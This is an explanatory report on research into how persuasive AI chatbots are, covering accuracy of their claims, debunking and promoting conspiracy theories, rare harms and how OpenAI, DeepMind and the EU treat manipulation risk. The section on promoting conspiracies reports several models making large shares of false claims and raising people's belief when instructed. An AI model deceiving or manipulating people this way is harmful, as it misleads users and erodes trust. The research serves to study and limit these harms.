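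The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. Across the whole study, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. Someone talking to one of the most persuasive chatbots would therefore encounter six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about one.

The false claims look more like a by-product of making a chatbot produce many claims than the cause of its persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

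The contest between AI and expert human persuaders supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

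Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would push that correlation towards zero, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. It would have to be much higher before anyone could rely on audiences to filter out falsehoods. If audiences can't do that, accuracy depends on the people who build and instruct the chatbot.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability to produce many relevant facts can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about a neutral topic. Belief, measured from 0 to 100, fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

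In the first experiment, the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded after two months, whereas in the *Levers* study, more than half of the change in policy attitudes had disappeared after one month. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the chatbot's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false.

*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers had inconsistently applied their criteria for screening participants. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that, according to the researchers, the findings hold in a reanalysis. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346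 in the second, and still report a reduction in conspiracy beliefs of about 20 per cent. The exact figures from 2024 warrant some caution, but later experiments also found that chatbots reduce these beliefs.

Two of these took place within days of a crisis, when a chatbot has few facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points compared with a neutral conversation. It also beat a list of the known facts, by 5.6 points for the Trump attempt and 6.5 for the Kirk killing, so the chatbot passes a stricter version of Tappin's test.

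It is unclear whether this made people more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But in the preplanned follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the chatbot had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

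AI can also help before a false story reaches people. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment with 4,293 American voters before the 2024 election. Some read a short AI-written article that warned about a false rumour and explained what was wrong with it. They then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from one in Breitbart. The warning lowered their confidence in the rumour by 0.55 points on a 10-point scale. The effect was smaller a week later.

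### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots are better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o, when allowed to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. A version without safeguards had similar effects.

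Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect when promoting conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left its effect when debunking them almost unchanged. The promotion effect fell partly because the model often ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for one, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context, which a fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time would miss.

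The researchers then compared four newer models without telling them to be accurate. The table shows what happened when they asked each one to promote a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Change in belief (0–100 scale) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory. Among the other three models, the one with the smallest share of false claims was the most persuasive, which fits the finding that a chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't come from false claims.

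Two results suggest that the harm is limited. In the experiments with GPT-4o, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the comparison of newer models, participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by less than 9 points after a conversation promoting the theory, whichever model was used, and chance could explain the rise. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would make such beliefs spread less.

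These participants were unsure to begin with, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic. Outside a study, nobody arranges an immediate correction. Even so, the experiments show that the size of a persuasion effect doesn't determine whether it does good or harm, because the same model did either depending on its instructions.

### Serious harm to a few people

Averages also hide how differently people respond. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, one participant began by thinking it 49 per cent likely that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. That estimate rose to 99 per cent after the conversation and fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

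Across all four experiments on promoting and debunking, Costello and colleagues compared people the AI had argued toward a belief with people it had argued away from one. The gap in belief change between the two groups was 17.5 points among the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 points among the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, while those who used it often changed them less.

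Averages could also hide people whose beliefs hardened, which is what Wardle and colleagues worry about. In the original analysis of the 2024 debunking study, estimated belief fell by between 6.6 and 20.5 points in every group the researchers could distinguish. That makes a backfire across a large group unlikely, but it can't rule one out for a few individuals.

A severe enough harm matters even when it is very rare. Suppose that using a chatbot triggers a mental health crisis in 1 user in 10,000. If 100 million people use the chatbot, 10,000 of them have a crisis. If each crisis lowers a person's wellbeing by 50 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the average across all users falls by 0.005 points, which no ordinary experiment could detect. A tiny benefit to everyone else would even make the average effect positive.

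If a chatbot harms 1 in 10,000 users, an experiment that gives it to 2,000 people has an 82 per cent chance of including nobody who is harmed. Finding no cases would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 670. Detecting harm is even harder if some people would have the same kind of crisis without the chatbot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 10 cases in 10,000 people to 11, researchers would need about 1.6 million people in each group.

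Evidence about rare harms therefore has to come from elsewhere. Doctors can report cases, companies can search their records for signs of distress, and researchers can check whether people admitted to hospital had used chatbots more than similar people who weren't. None of these methods shows cause as well as an experiment does, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Even a small change in how ChatGPT responds could therefore affect many vulnerable people. But the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems, and it may have helped some of these people.

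### What institutions treat as evidence

Companies and regulators have drawn different conclusions about AI persuasion, partly because their rules ask for different kinds of evidence.

OpenAI tracked persuasion under its first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework. The new version covered only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk also had to be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm had to be either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

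The removal isn't evidence that OpenAI's models are only weakly persuasive. By that definition, a false message that decided an election might not count as severe harm, however many votes it changed.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. These criteria cover most of the four conditions, and the word "additional" implies a counterfactual comparison. A shift in attitudes towards housing policy wouldn't be enough, because the threshold also requires changed behaviour and severe harm.

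Tappin explains that Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its global turnover. But neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what to compare the decision with. The comparison could be with the decision a person would have made without AI, with a more neutral version of the same chatbot or after an internet search. Tappin knew of no major enforcement case by mid-2026, so the question was still open.

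Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four major risks from their most advanced models, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The code mentions manipulation that targets important decision-makers as well as large populations. Including decision-makers is sensible, because a chatbot that misleads one minister may do more damage than one that slightly shifts the views of a million voters.

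The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts published in February 2026, sets no threshold. It concluded that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and that real-world manipulation with AI had happened but was not widespread. The contest with debaters and canvassers has since strengthened the first finding, because AI was more persuasive than they were, but it provides no evidence about real-world manipulation.

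The EU code concerns what a model could do, so an average effect of 13.9 points on policy attitudes is directly relevant to it. This effect meets only part of DeepMind's test and has little bearing on OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Institutions could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether to list persuasion as a risk.

### Whether to act before there is proof

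The best argument for acting early is that proof of harm may come too late or never. The Fox News study came out seven years after the election it examined, and AI's influence will be harder to measure. A government that waits for an equally good study of AI may wait through several elections, and if AI changes the result of one, that can't be undone.

Some precautions also have little downside. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by more than half and did not measurably weaken its power to debunk them. GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build similar behaviour into a capable model. People can reasonably think that companies should take steps like these without knowing how many votes a lying chatbot would change.

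The argument against acting on weak evidence is that warnings and rules also do harm. If people hear that AI decides elections, the losing side has an excuse to reject the result. Broad warnings may make people distrust accurate answers as well as false ones. Rules that stop chatbots from discussing politics would also stop them from correcting rumours, and a government that can decide which persuasion counts as manipulation can use that power against its critics. These harms are as hard to measure as those of AI persuasion, so anyone who demands proof should apply the same standard to both.

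The two arguments conflict less when applied to particular measures. The existing experiments justify accuracy tests, records of misuse and access for independent researchers, because these would be useful even if AI turned out to have little influence on votes. The experiments don't justify banning political conversations with chatbots. Before imposing a ban, a government should have evidence that those conversations leave voters worse off than whatever would replace them.

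Some of that evidence is easy to collect now but may be impossible to collect later. If a company changes how its chatbot answers political questions in some randomly chosen regions first, researchers can compare those regions with the others only until the others get the new version too.
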